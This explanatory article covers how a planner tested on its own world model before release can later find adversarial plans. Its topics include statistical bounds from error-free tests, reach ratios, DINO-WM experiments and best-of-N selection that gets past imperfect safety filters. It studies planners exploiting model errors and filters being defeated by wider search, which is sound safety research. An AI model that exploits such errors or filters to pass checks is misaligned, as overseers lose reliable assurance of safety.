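# Why a Planner Tested Before Deployment Can Search Further After It

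## What does it mean to test a world model with its own planner?

A world model is a learned or hand-written model that predicts the results of actions. A planner is a search procedure that uses those predictions to compare candidate plans and choose one. A warehouse robot that has both can compare several hundred routes to a shelf before it moves. Because the robot acts on these predictions, an error in the world model can cause a collision, so developers try to find such errors before release. In one method, the self-test, the developer runs the planner on the world model it will use, carries out the resulting plans where a failure would do little harm, and looks for plans that fail although the model predicted success.

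A clean self-test is evidence about the plans the planner found during the test. After release, the same system may find others because it has more time for each decision, plans further ahead, keeps learning, receives new tasks or runs as thousands of copies. The further the search in deployment goes beyond the search in the test, the less the clean result is worth.

### World models and safety proofs

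According to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a world model needs at least a representation of the current state and a way to predict how each available action would change it. Many current world models are neural networks that learn from video or robot recordings. Some of these, called latent world models, predict a compressed code of the next camera image instead of the image itself. Other world models are ordinary programs, such as code that a language model writes to simulate a game after reading its rules.

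To plan, the search procedure gives the model a candidate sequence of actions, reads the predicted states one step at a time, and computes a cost, such as the remaining distance to the goal. Many planners carry out only the first few actions and then plan again from wherever the robot ends up. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this use of a world model from training a policy on imagined experience and from evaluating another system's behaviour. They point out that in planning, the search determines which parts of the model matter most.

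A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, for example that a robot arm never comes within ten centimetres of a person. World models and safety specifications are two of the three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The third part is a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. The verifier needs a world model to do this for real-world outcomes, because a rule about harm to people concerns what actions cause, and the world model predicts those effects.

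The proof therefore holds relative to the world model. If the model leaves out a staircase, the real robot could fall down it even if the proof that it never falls is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for discounting such a proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. The value of ε has to apply to the states that the system will actually enter, and a value measured on other states may be far too low.

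Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that the model can include an estimate of its own uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. On their scale for world models, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law is at level 4. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that are open to formal analysis from the start.

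Developers already use learned models as safety checkers, and Liu and colleagues warn that a wrong model used this way gives false assurance of safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this problem in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot arm. Its baseline safety filters learn what is dangerous from the world model's predictions, so they can miss dangers where those predictions are wrong.

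### Three ways of searching

The simplest search is best-of-N sampling, which generates N candidates, scores each and keeps the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its use with language models. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and a learned reward model scores each by predicting how good people would find it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated robots. A fixed policy proposes up to 75 short action sequences, a physics simulator predicts five control steps of each, and the robot carries out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress.

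In each round, the cross-entropy method samples a pool of plans from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and refits the distribution to them for the next round. In the experiments in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), each round draws 300 action sequences and keeps 30, and after 30 rounds the planner returns the mean of the final distribution. That makes 9,000 candidates for one plan of 25 actions. *LeWorldModel* (2026) notes that the method may not end at the best plan overall. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) traces the method to a technique for estimating the probability of rare events, and in planning it likewise concentrates its samples on regions that plain random sampling would hardly ever hit.

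Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006 and first made its name in the game of Go, grows a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each iteration into four phases. The algorithm follows promising branches down to the edge of the tree, adds a new state there, plays the game out at random from that state, and passes the result back up the path. In the standard version it chooses at each node the action with the highest value of

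Q(s,a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ),

where Q(s,a) is the average result of action a in state s so far, N(s) and N(s,a) count visits to the state and tries of the action, and C sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. Good-looking lines of play get most of the iterations. The user sets the budget as a number of iterations or as a time limit, and can stop the search at any moment and take the best action found.

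### Why search finds the model's errors

A plan has a true cost c and a predicted cost ĉ = c + e, where e is the model's error. The planner has access only to ĉ. As Tian and colleagues explain, some plans get a low ĉ because they are good and others because the model underestimates their cost, and a planner that keeps the plans with the lowest predictions keeps both kinds. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered until a classifier confidently mislabels them.

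Even very rare errors can determine which plan the planner picks. Suppose it compares 1,000 routes, each with a true cost of 10, and the model predicts 999 of them correctly but gives the last one a cost of 2. The model is right 99.9% of the time, yet the planner always picks the route it got wrong, because that route has the lowest predicted cost. Adding more candidates can lower the smallest predicted cost but never raise it. Whether the true cost also falls depends on how much of the drop comes from the true cost c and how much from the error e.

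*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives a simulated example small enough to follow by hand. A cart starts near the middle of a straight track. A reward of 0.3 lies to the left, and a reward of 1.0 lies further away to the right, behind a wall, so the right plan is to go left. Aguilar Martín then deletes the wall from the world model, which stays exact wherever the wall plays no part. A planner that uses this model predicts that the cart will coast through to the larger reward. It drives the cart right, and the cart hits the wall and stays there. Replanning at every step does not free the cart, because the model predicts a clear track each time. The states and actions around the wall are the model's error region, where its predictions are wrong enough to matter.

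Suppose instead that the model contained a wall on the right that did not exist. The planner would go left, collect the small reward and never reach the place where the model is wrong. Searching for good plans tends to expose errors that make a plan look better than it is, but it can miss errors that make a plan look worse, at least until something else changes and gives the planner a reason to try that plan.

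### The case for the self-test

Developers often accept a world model once its predictions match reality on a random sample of situations. However, *Where World Models Break* (2026) observes that a local error can change which action ranks first even when average accuracy remains strong. Much of a random sample also consists of states that no competent planner would enter, and the sample may miss the few that the planner heads for, so the planner's own choices are a good guide to where the model needs to be accurate.

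An experiment with a small purpose-built game illustrates how a planner can expose errors that random play misses. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) took a deliberately wrong model that had passed 2,000 random play-throughs without a mismatch, and replaced one of those play-throughs with a competent planner's. The check then found four mismatches and rejected the model. The planner was a trusted reference that played the true game, so the result supports planner-guided testing in general and the self-test only by analogy.

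Tian and colleagues ran something much closer to a self-test, on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with latent world models. They ran the planner once on each problem with its usual budget and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. If some round's plan solves the problem and the final plan fails, the search has replaced a working plan with an adversarial one. The test needs no retraining, and about 50 problems are enough for a first look. By this measure, seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner needed repair. The plans have to be executed because the predicted cost was about as low for the plans that failed as for those that worked, so a self-test that used only the world model would have missed the failures.

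The developer can also use the failures to improve the world model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer runs the planner in the real environment, adds the failed runs to the training data, fine-tunes the world model, retrains the planner and starts over. According to the paper, this can fix much of the planner's exploitation of model errors.

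The self-test is one form of falsification, the search for a case that shows a model or a safety claim to be wrong. Other forms look for errors directly. *Where World Models Break*, for example, uses a limited number of queries to search for valid starting conditions or action sequences on which the model forecasts badly, whether or not any planner would choose them. A planner in a self-test searches for plans with good predicted outcomes and finds errors as a by-product. The test therefore resembles what the system will do, but its result depends on the particular search used.

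*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a test result depends on the planner. On a set of published benchmarks, a different planner with the same world models, costs and budgets avoided 74 of 135 reported failures, so at least 55% of those failures came from the search rather than the model. A success rate therefore describes a model and planner together, as does a self-test that finds no failures.

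### Search reach

Even with "the same planner", the test result can depend on how the planner generates candidate plans. In the cart example, Aguilar Martín found that the missing wall made no difference when the planner drew each action of a candidate plan independently. Pushes to the left and right largely cancelled out, so no candidate reached a distant reward within the planning horizon, and the candidates ranked exactly the same under the faulty model as under the correct one. When the candidates held the same push for several steps, the planner drove into the wall. A self-test with the weaker search would have missed the fault.

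The two cases differ in search reach, the set of plans and states that a planner is likely to examine or bring about. Five things can widen that reach after release.

- The search budget can grow. This is the computation that goes into one decision, which developers count in candidates, iterations, simulations or tokens. Khattar and colleagues describe extra computation during deployment as a cheaper way to adapt a robot than retraining it. Where the budget is a time limit, faster hardware is enough.
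- The horizon can lengthen, so that plans extend more steps ahead. For agents that run on language models, the horizon is how long a task runs.
- The system can keep learning. Liu and colleagues list memory, maps, tools, retrieved documents and software updates among the things that extend what a robot's world model draws on over time.
- Tasks and users can change, and so can the people around the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a million safe test miles behind it, whose record may stop being a guide if human drivers grow used to such cars and drive more aggressively near them.
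- The number of copies can rise. A copy is one running instance of the same system, and a thousand copies can get through in a day what one would need years to do.

Searching further can also improve a planner's performance. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that a wider search and more frequent replanning both raised success without any change to the model's scoring. But the test never tried some of the plans that bring this improvement, so its clean result does not necessarily apply to them.

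Search reach concerns the case in which the developer releases exactly the system that passed the test, and that system then searches more than it did in the test. If the developer instead releases a stronger system, with a larger network or a better search algorithm, few people would expect the test result to carry over without further argument, because the test was of a different system. Learning after release is a borderline case because it changes the model's contents. The system still counts as the same one if it learns by the procedure it had at release, but not once the developer replaces it with a successor.

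## What does a test that finds no error prove?

A self-test is a sample of runs, each of which either meets the world model's error region or misses it. If every run misses it, the planner may never meet an error, or it may meet errors too rarely for one to appear in the sample. The developer can use elementary probability to work out how rare the errors must be, and under what condition the answer still holds after release.

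### The chance that a flaw escapes

Let r be the probability that one run meets a particular flaw, so that a run misses it with probability 1 − r. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the others, the flaw escapes all N of them with probability

(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN).

Suppose a warehouse robot's world model is wrong about wet floors, and the planner sends the robot onto a wet floor in one of every 1,000 runs on average. A test of 1,000 runs misses this flaw 37% of the time, and a test of 3,000 runs misses it 5% of the time. If the planner sends the robot onto a wet floor in only one of every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs misses the flaw 90% of the time.

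After release, the robots run many more times, with the same risk on each run. Over a million runs, the one-in-10,000 flaw should turn up about 100 times. It will almost certainly appear in deployment, even though the test will probably miss it.

### From a clean result to a bound

The developer does not know r and has to reason backwards from the clean result. Let μ be the probability that one run meets any part of the error region. If μ were larger than some value ε, the chance of N clean runs would be below (1 − ε)^N, which is itself below e^(−εN). Setting e^(−εN) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. After N clean runs, with confidence 1 − δ,

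μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

Aguilar Martín proves this bound for the part of a game's world model that infers hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. The proof does not use the size of the game, so the bound applies equally to a game with a dozen situations and to one with billions.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a thousand runs without an error give a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the error rate. At that bound, a million runs after release could include up to 3,000 bad ones, though the real number may be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no error.

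Doctors know this as a rule of thumb. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications in n operations that the risk could still be as high as 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts for 95% confidence: 29 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%.

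Engineers use the same arithmetic for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) note in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the resulting bound applies to one specific pattern of demands. They report that the primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station in Britain went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. Supporting that claim at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 tests without a failure.

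Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs without a failure. By the estimate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion such runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a similarly strict requirement for civil aircraft, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

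A partial proof can reduce the number of test runs needed. If a verifier proves that a program is correct except in a leftover region that one run in a million enters, 3,000 clean runs inside that region are enough to support the one-in-a-billion claim. But the one-in-a-million figure depends on how people use the program, and it could rise if they later use it differently.

A test that finds no error is stronger evidence against a common fault than against a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference for harmful answers from language models, using a benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. Kaur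 concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### What the bound takes for granted

The bound depends on the number of independent runs. A developer who tests a planner on 100 warehouse layouts, ten times each with tiny variations, may have closer to 100 independent runs than 1,000, and the bound for 100 runs is 3%. Independence is easier to defend for a reactor protection system because, as Bishop and Povyakalo explain, the system normally resets after each shutdown and starts the next test from the same state. A robot that carries a map or a memory from one task to the next does not reset in this way. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious bounds for an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent, based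 on how strongly the assessor held various beliefs before testing.

The test must also detect every error that a run encounters. If it detects only half of them, the chance that a run both encounters an error and reveals it is μ/2, and 1,000 clean runs bound μ at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. For some kinds of software, faster computers have made detection the more pressing problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster simulation had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the check that decides what counts as a failure, can be trusted. For a planner, that equipment includes the simulator, and no number of runs will reveal an error that the simulator shares with the world model.

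The developer has to fix the system before drawing the test runs. If the same runs also helped to build the world model, the model may fit them and be wrong elsewhere. Aguilar Martín gives a weaker bound for this case, which allows for every program that the developer could have ended up with. For programs of at most ℓ bits it is

((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte of code, a bound of 0.3% takes about 2.3 million clean runs instead of 1,000. The test takes far fewer runs if they are drawn fresh after the model is finished.

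Repairs raise the same problem. When a test of a reactor protection system finds a failure, engineers correct the software and start the count of tests again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be than the old one. A developer who runs 1,000 tests, repairs the three failures and reruns only those three cases has not tested the repaired system on the other 997.

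Starting again each time is hard for systems that fail often and in many ways. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead bound the probability that the next run shows a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every run and stop once it is low enough. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of language-model coding agents, in which they counted 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to put the probability of a new kind of failure below 10%, at 95% confidence. By comparison, 29 runs without a failure are enough to put the probability of any failure below 10% at the same confidence. The bound leaves out the kinds of failure already seen, so it is useful only if the developer has dealt with them.

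Li and colleagues also examined using another language model, instead of a reliable judge, to decide which sessions failed. Trusting its labels would void the guarantee, because it can mark real failures as successes. Their best remedy sent a random share of sessions for reliable labelling and corrected for the difference between the two sets of labels. This cut the reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

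### When deployment differs from the test

Even when all these conditions hold, μ is only the chance of meeting an error in a run like those in the test. Kaur separately requires that the test inputs represent deployment, and increasing N cannot satisfy that requirement. The bound can still apply to deployment if the developer can limit how much deployment differs from the test.

Suppose that deployment makes no region of states and plans more than C times as likely as the test did. The number C is the reach ratio. The limit has to hold for every region because nobody knows where the error region is. The test showed that a test run meets the error region with probability at most ln(1/δ)/N, so a run in deployment meets it with probability at most

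C · ln(1/δ) / N.

With C = 1, the bound is unchanged. With C = 10, the error rate after a thousand clean runs could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 bad runs in a million. The developer would need 10,000 clean runs to bring the bound back to 0.3%. Once C passes 334, the bound exceeds 100%, so the thousand runs no longer limit the possible error rate in deployment.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive this formula for protection systems and apply it to a system that passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which gives a bound of 0.1%. One class is rare and accounts for only six of the tests. Conditions then change, and that class rises from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, making it 51 times as common. The formula now gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%, even though the software is unchanged and has never failed. The exact figure is 39% of 10.2%, because six tests without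 a failure can only show that the system fails on fewer than 39% of demands in that class. If the developer had run 300 extra tests on the rare class, the bound would have risen only to about 0.22%.

For a planner that chooses sequences of actions, the ratio can grow much faster. In a game with at most b choices per move, random play makes any given choice with probability at least 1/b, while a skilled player may make it every time. Over d moves these ratios multiply, so C can be as large as b^d. Aguilar Martín computes this limit for two small poker games. In three-card Kuhn poker, b is 2 and d is 3, so C is at most 8. A clean test of 80 random games bounds the error rate at 3.7% for random play and 30% for any other way of playing. In six-card Leduc poker, b is 3 and d is 8, so C can reach 6,561, and even after 8,000 clean random games the bound for other ways of playing is above 100%.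 These are worst cases, but in Beacon, a game Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, skilled play always reaches a region that random play reaches once in 65,536 games.

If the test could not reach a region at all, C has no finite value and no bound follows. For example, a robot tested with plans of 25 steps never reaches a staircase that takes at least 40 steps to get to, so no number of these tests gives evidence about what the world model predicts there.

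The five changes that can widen search reach after release affect these formulas differently.

| Change after release | Number of runs | Reach ratio C |
|---|---|---|
| Larger search budget | Unchanged | Rises when the search chooses plans that it rarely or never chose in the test |
| Longer horizon | Unchanged, though each run has more steps | Rises, and has no limit if some states lie beyond the tested horizon |
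| Continued learning | Unchanged | Rises when what the system has learned sends it to new places; the error region can also move |
| New tasks and users | Often rises | Rises, and has no limit for places that no tested task led to |
| More copies | Rises | Stays at 1 if the copies work separately on the same mix of tasks |

Running more copies doesn't change the bound on each run, but it multiplies the number of runs. The other four changes can weaken the bound itself, and the effects combine. For example, a fleet of 1,000 robots with a reach ratio of 10 has 1,000 times as many runs as one robot, and the risk in each run is up to ten times the tested risk.

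The formula covers changes in where the system goes, but not changes in what happens there, such as a floor that has become slippery since the test or a world model that has learned something false. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change for classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. In one experiment, requests that the classifier should have declined rose to 30% of the total, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix brought precision back to 93.5%, although the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests stayed the same, reweighting could not help because the mix had not changed. Only fresh labels helped, and after a large enough change the recalibrated classifier stopped answering altogether.

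Using the formula also requires a value for C. Li and colleagues designed a version of their method for tests that differ from deployment, and it requires the ratio between the two to be known and bounded. A developer can guarantee a bound by drawing a fixed share of the test runs from the deployment mix. If half of the runs come from that mix, C is at most 2, whatever the other half contains. But the developer has to know what deployment will look like. The developer can't determine C from the test runs alone, because they contain no information about where a later, wider search will go.

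### A missing rule that random play rarely meets

Aguilar Martín built a case in which a rule comes up far more often in the planner's search than in the test before it. A language model writes a program from the rules of a board game, and this program is the world model. It passes the test if it reproduces every move in a sample of about 40 randomly played games. The planner then plays the real game, using the program for Monte Carlo tree search.

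The game is a form of chess on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, counting each side's moves separately, the player with more pieces wins instead of the game being a draw. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random players usually lose a general early. When competent planners play each other, many more games last to the limit, and the rule decides about half of them.

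The language model then received the rules without the tiebreak. With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the missing rule escapes the test with probability

(1 − 0.0253)^40 ≈ 0.36.

In 20 attempts with the same incomplete rules, nine programs passed with 100% accuracy. In all nine cases, the tiebreak happened to decide none of the random games used in the test. In ten other attempts the sample included a game that the tiebreak decided, and none of those programs passed.

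To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that lacks only the tiebreak. A planner using this program played 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules, at 600 simulations per move, and scored 0.404, counting draws as half a win. A planner with the full rules scored 0.495 against another in the same setting, so the missing rule lowered the score by about 0.09. The language model's programs that passed the test scored lower still, at 0.345, probably because they had other small faults. Yet a program without the rule was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. The positions it got wrong made up less than 1% of the total but included those that decided games.

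Aguilar Martín combines the two quantities in a law for the expected harm from a faulty model:

harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N,

where the play cost is the drop in win rate when the flaw survives the test. With a play cost of 0.091, the expected harm is about 0.033 for a test of 40 random games and 0.012 for a test of 80. The escape probability is exact for independent games. The play cost is a measurement, and it depends on the planner and the opponent. The law also assumes that the language model writes down every rule it sees in the sample, which it often fails to do even with many examples, so the real harm can be greater.

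Changing the move limit separates the two factors. As the limit rose from 30 to 60 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 13% to 7%. The planner's games reached it 18%, 24% and 28% of the time, and with 120 games at each setting, those differences could be due to chance. A higher limit therefore makes random games less likely to reach the rule without making the planner's games less likely to reach it. A test of 40 random games misses the rule about 1% of the time at a limit of 60 moves and 77% of the time at a limit of 140.

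The play cost has a ceiling that depends directly on search reach. If the planner plays the same game twice with the same random seed, once with the correct model and once with the faulty one, it makes the same moves in both games until the search first queries the model about a position in the error region. The play cost therefore cannot exceed the probability that the search makes such a query at least once during a game. Positions that the search examines but the game never reaches count too, so a wider search can raise this ceiling even if the game itself never enters the error region.

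Such a gap is not easy to produce. Aguilar Martín first looked for one in three small games with complete rules, using two sizes of language model and five attempts for each combination, and found none. Programs that passed the random test were also correct on the positions the planner visited, and accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play. In games this small, no plausible wrong program could fit all 40 random play-throughs.

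Five candidate rules for Connect Four produced no gap either. Those that strongly affected skilled play all decided at least 12% of random games, and a sample of 40 almost always includes at least one such game. The chess variant is different because skilled players keep their generals alive and reach a part of the game that random players seldom reach. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak for that reason, so the experiment shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

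The test in these experiments used random play, so the result supports testing with the planner instead. If each planner game had an even chance of being decided by the tiebreak, a five-game test would miss it only 3% of the time. A real self-test might miss it more often, since a planner whose model lacks the tiebreak does not favor keeping extra pieces until the limit. But it would have to miss far more than 3% of the time before random play became the better test.

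The same arithmetic applies when the narrower search is an earlier run of the planner itself. In the harm law, r depends on the search run during the test, while the play cost depends on the search run after release. If the developer later gives the planner ten times the budget, the play cost can rise, but r stays where it was when the test ended.

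## What does a longer search on each decision change?

A planner with a larger search budget compares more candidate plans before it acts, or refines them over more rounds. The extra search can find a better plan, or an adversarial plan that the world model rates above a good plan the planner already had. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes on tasks with the same name. A developer who ran a self-test at a small budget needs to know which outcome to expect from a larger one.

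### Good plans lost to further search

Tian and colleagues measured the effect by executing the planner's current plan after every round of the cross-entropy method. In their Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner uses DINO-WM, a publicly released latent world model that predicts features of future camera images. The agent follows the chosen plan without replanning.

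The plan from round 11 solves 56% of the 148 problems, compared with 39% for the plan from round 30 and 28% for the plan from round 60. The predicted cost falls throughout, but the true cost starts to rise after round 11. A developer who watched only the predictions would think the search was still making progress.

The success rate doesn't show all the losses, since a later round can solve one problem but fail on another that an earlier round had solved. Within the first 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

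Other tasks showed smaller losses. With LeWorldModel, another latent world model, success at moving a cube with a robot arm peaked at 68% and ended at 64%. On a second task with two rooms, it fell from 80% to 77%. Of the thirteen combinations in the study, the seven that needed repair lost between 14% and 68% of the problems that some round had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two lost none. The seven included all three world models and both planners. The largest loss, 68%, occurred on the same Wall task with MPPI, a planner that weights its candidates by predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number of the best.

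To see why later rounds did harm, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By round 20, the planner had discarded the plainly bad candidates, and most of the remaining differences in predicted cost came from errors in the world model.

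On Wall, the error came from the training data. Each unit of action moves the agent two units in the recorded images but only one unit in the recorded positions. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the true change in the agent's position, and the adversarial plans rely on this error by using actions that are too large. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the planner solved 82% of the problems at 30 rounds and lost only 5% of those it had solved along the way. The study's sharpest decline therefore depends on one flaw in one dataset, though six other combinations also lost a substantial share of their working plans.

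### Telling bad plans from good ones without executing them

None of the scores that Tian and colleagues tested could reliably identify adversarial plans from the world model's own output. If one could, the planner could discard those plans, and a longer search would do little harm. They measured how often each score correctly ranked a failing plan against a working one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, the robot-arm task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest state in the training data did slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores was right 56% of the time on Wall and 63% on Cube.

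These scores fail because the planner selects plans whose predicted final state looks like the goal. Working and adversarial plans therefore both have convincing predicted final states. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is.

Actions are a slightly better sign of an adversarial plan, at least on Wall, where some such plans use actions larger than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the range of the training data reduced losses on Wall from 52% to 37%. Losses on Cube stayed at 16%, because nearly all the actions were already within range and the model mispredicted their combined effect.

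The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts for them. A small second network learns from recorded data to look at two successive states and estimate the actions that led from one to the other. The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sequences of five actions end in the same place, so the network estimates only their sum. For each candidate plan, the check computes the mismatch r, the average squared difference between the estimated sums and the planned ones. The planner then minimises

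ĉ + λr

instead of the predicted cost ĉ alone, where λ sets the weight of the mismatch. If a plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states show a small one, r is high. The planner prefers a working plan to an adversarial one when

λ(r_adversarial − r_working) > ĉ_working − ĉ_adversarial,

that is, when the difference in mismatch outweighs the model's mistaken preference. The check does not have to recognise an adversarial plan in isolation. It only has to push such plans down the ranking.

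The table shows the share of problems that the final plan solved at three budgets, without replanning.

| Search budget | Wall | Wall with check | Cube | Cube with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds of 300 candidates | 39% | 76% | 64% | 79% |
| 30 rounds of 900 candidates | 45% | 78% | 59% | 78% |
| 60 rounds of 300 candidates | 28% | 65% | 64% | 82% |

The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time in these tests and needs no change to the world model. It does better than stopping the search early, which reaches a 56% success rate on Wall even when the search stops at the best possible round. The check also raised MPPI's success rate on Wall from 56% to 94% with JEPA-WM, the third world model in the study.

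Even so, with the check, success on Wall was 11 points lower at 60 rounds than at 30. The check improves the planner at both budgets, but a developer who tested the repaired planner at 30 rounds would still overestimate its success at 60. For the planners that rarely lost a working plan, the check did not significantly improve success, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

The table also compares two ways of using a larger search budget. Tripling the number of candidates per round made no significant difference to the unrepaired planner, but doubling the number of rounds lowered its score on Wall by 11 points. More candidates give each round a better sample, while more rounds let the planner move further from where it started.

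### How failure grows with the number of candidates

In the cross-entropy method, each round builds on the last, which makes the failure rate hard to calculate. Best-of-N sampling is simpler because its candidates are independent. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) work out how often best-of-N sampling fails with an imperfect safety filter. The filter discards every candidate it classifies as unsafe, and the planner returns the remaining one with the highest predicted reward, which corresponds to the lowest predicted cost. Their experiments use language models that choose among answers, but the theorems also cover a planner that chooses among complete plans, as long as it draws them independently from one fixed distribution.

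In the simplest case there are only two possible plans. The safe one comes up with probability 1 − ε. The unsafe one comes up with probability ε, passes the filter by mistake, and has the higher predicted reward. The planner then returns the unsafe plan whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

When ε is 0.01, that chance is 1% for one candidate, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The same expression gives the chance that a test of N runs encounters a flaw of frequency ε. The developer wants this chance to be high during testing, but in a deployed planner it is the chance of acting on the flaw.

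A more accurate filter delays the failure without preventing it. In the two-plan case, the typical errors of the filter and of the reward predictions are proportional to √ε, so both become negligible as ε shrinks. But a search over about 3/ε candidates still fails with 95% probability.

With many possible plans, the result depends on which group produces the highest predicted rewards. For any threshold t, let A(t) be the probability that one sampled plan is safe, passes the filter and has a predicted reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe plan. If no safe candidate exceeds t and at least one unsafe candidate does, the planner returns an unsafe plan, so it fails with probability at least

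(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N.

Wachi and colleagues prove that failure becomes certain as N grows if there are thresholds t_N, which may change with N, such that

N·A(t_N) → 0 and N·B(t_N) → ∞.

Here N·A(t_N) is the expected number of safe candidates above the threshold, and N·B(t_N) is the expected number of unsafe ones. Under this condition, almost all plans with high enough scores are unsafe. In statistical terms, the unsafe plans have the heavier upper tail, which can be true however rare they are overall.

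A simulation in the paper illustrates the condition. In it, 39% of the candidates are safe, 1% are unsafe but pass the filter, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe candidates are worth much less, but their predicted rewards contain five times as much noise. With one candidate, 2.3% of the plans that pass the filter are unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, the planner returns an unsafe plan 99.96% of the time. A planner that picks at random among the accepted candidates stays near the original rate however many it draws, so selecting by predicted reward causes the rise. Wachi and colleagues also prove that selection rules close to this random choice have a bound that does not grow with N.

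*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies the same contest between correct and incorrect answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Suppose that the predicted rewards for correct and incorrect answers each follow a bell curve. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if correct answers have the higher mean. With very many candidates, the one with the highest predicted reward almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means, so accuracy approaches 100% if that group is the correct answers.

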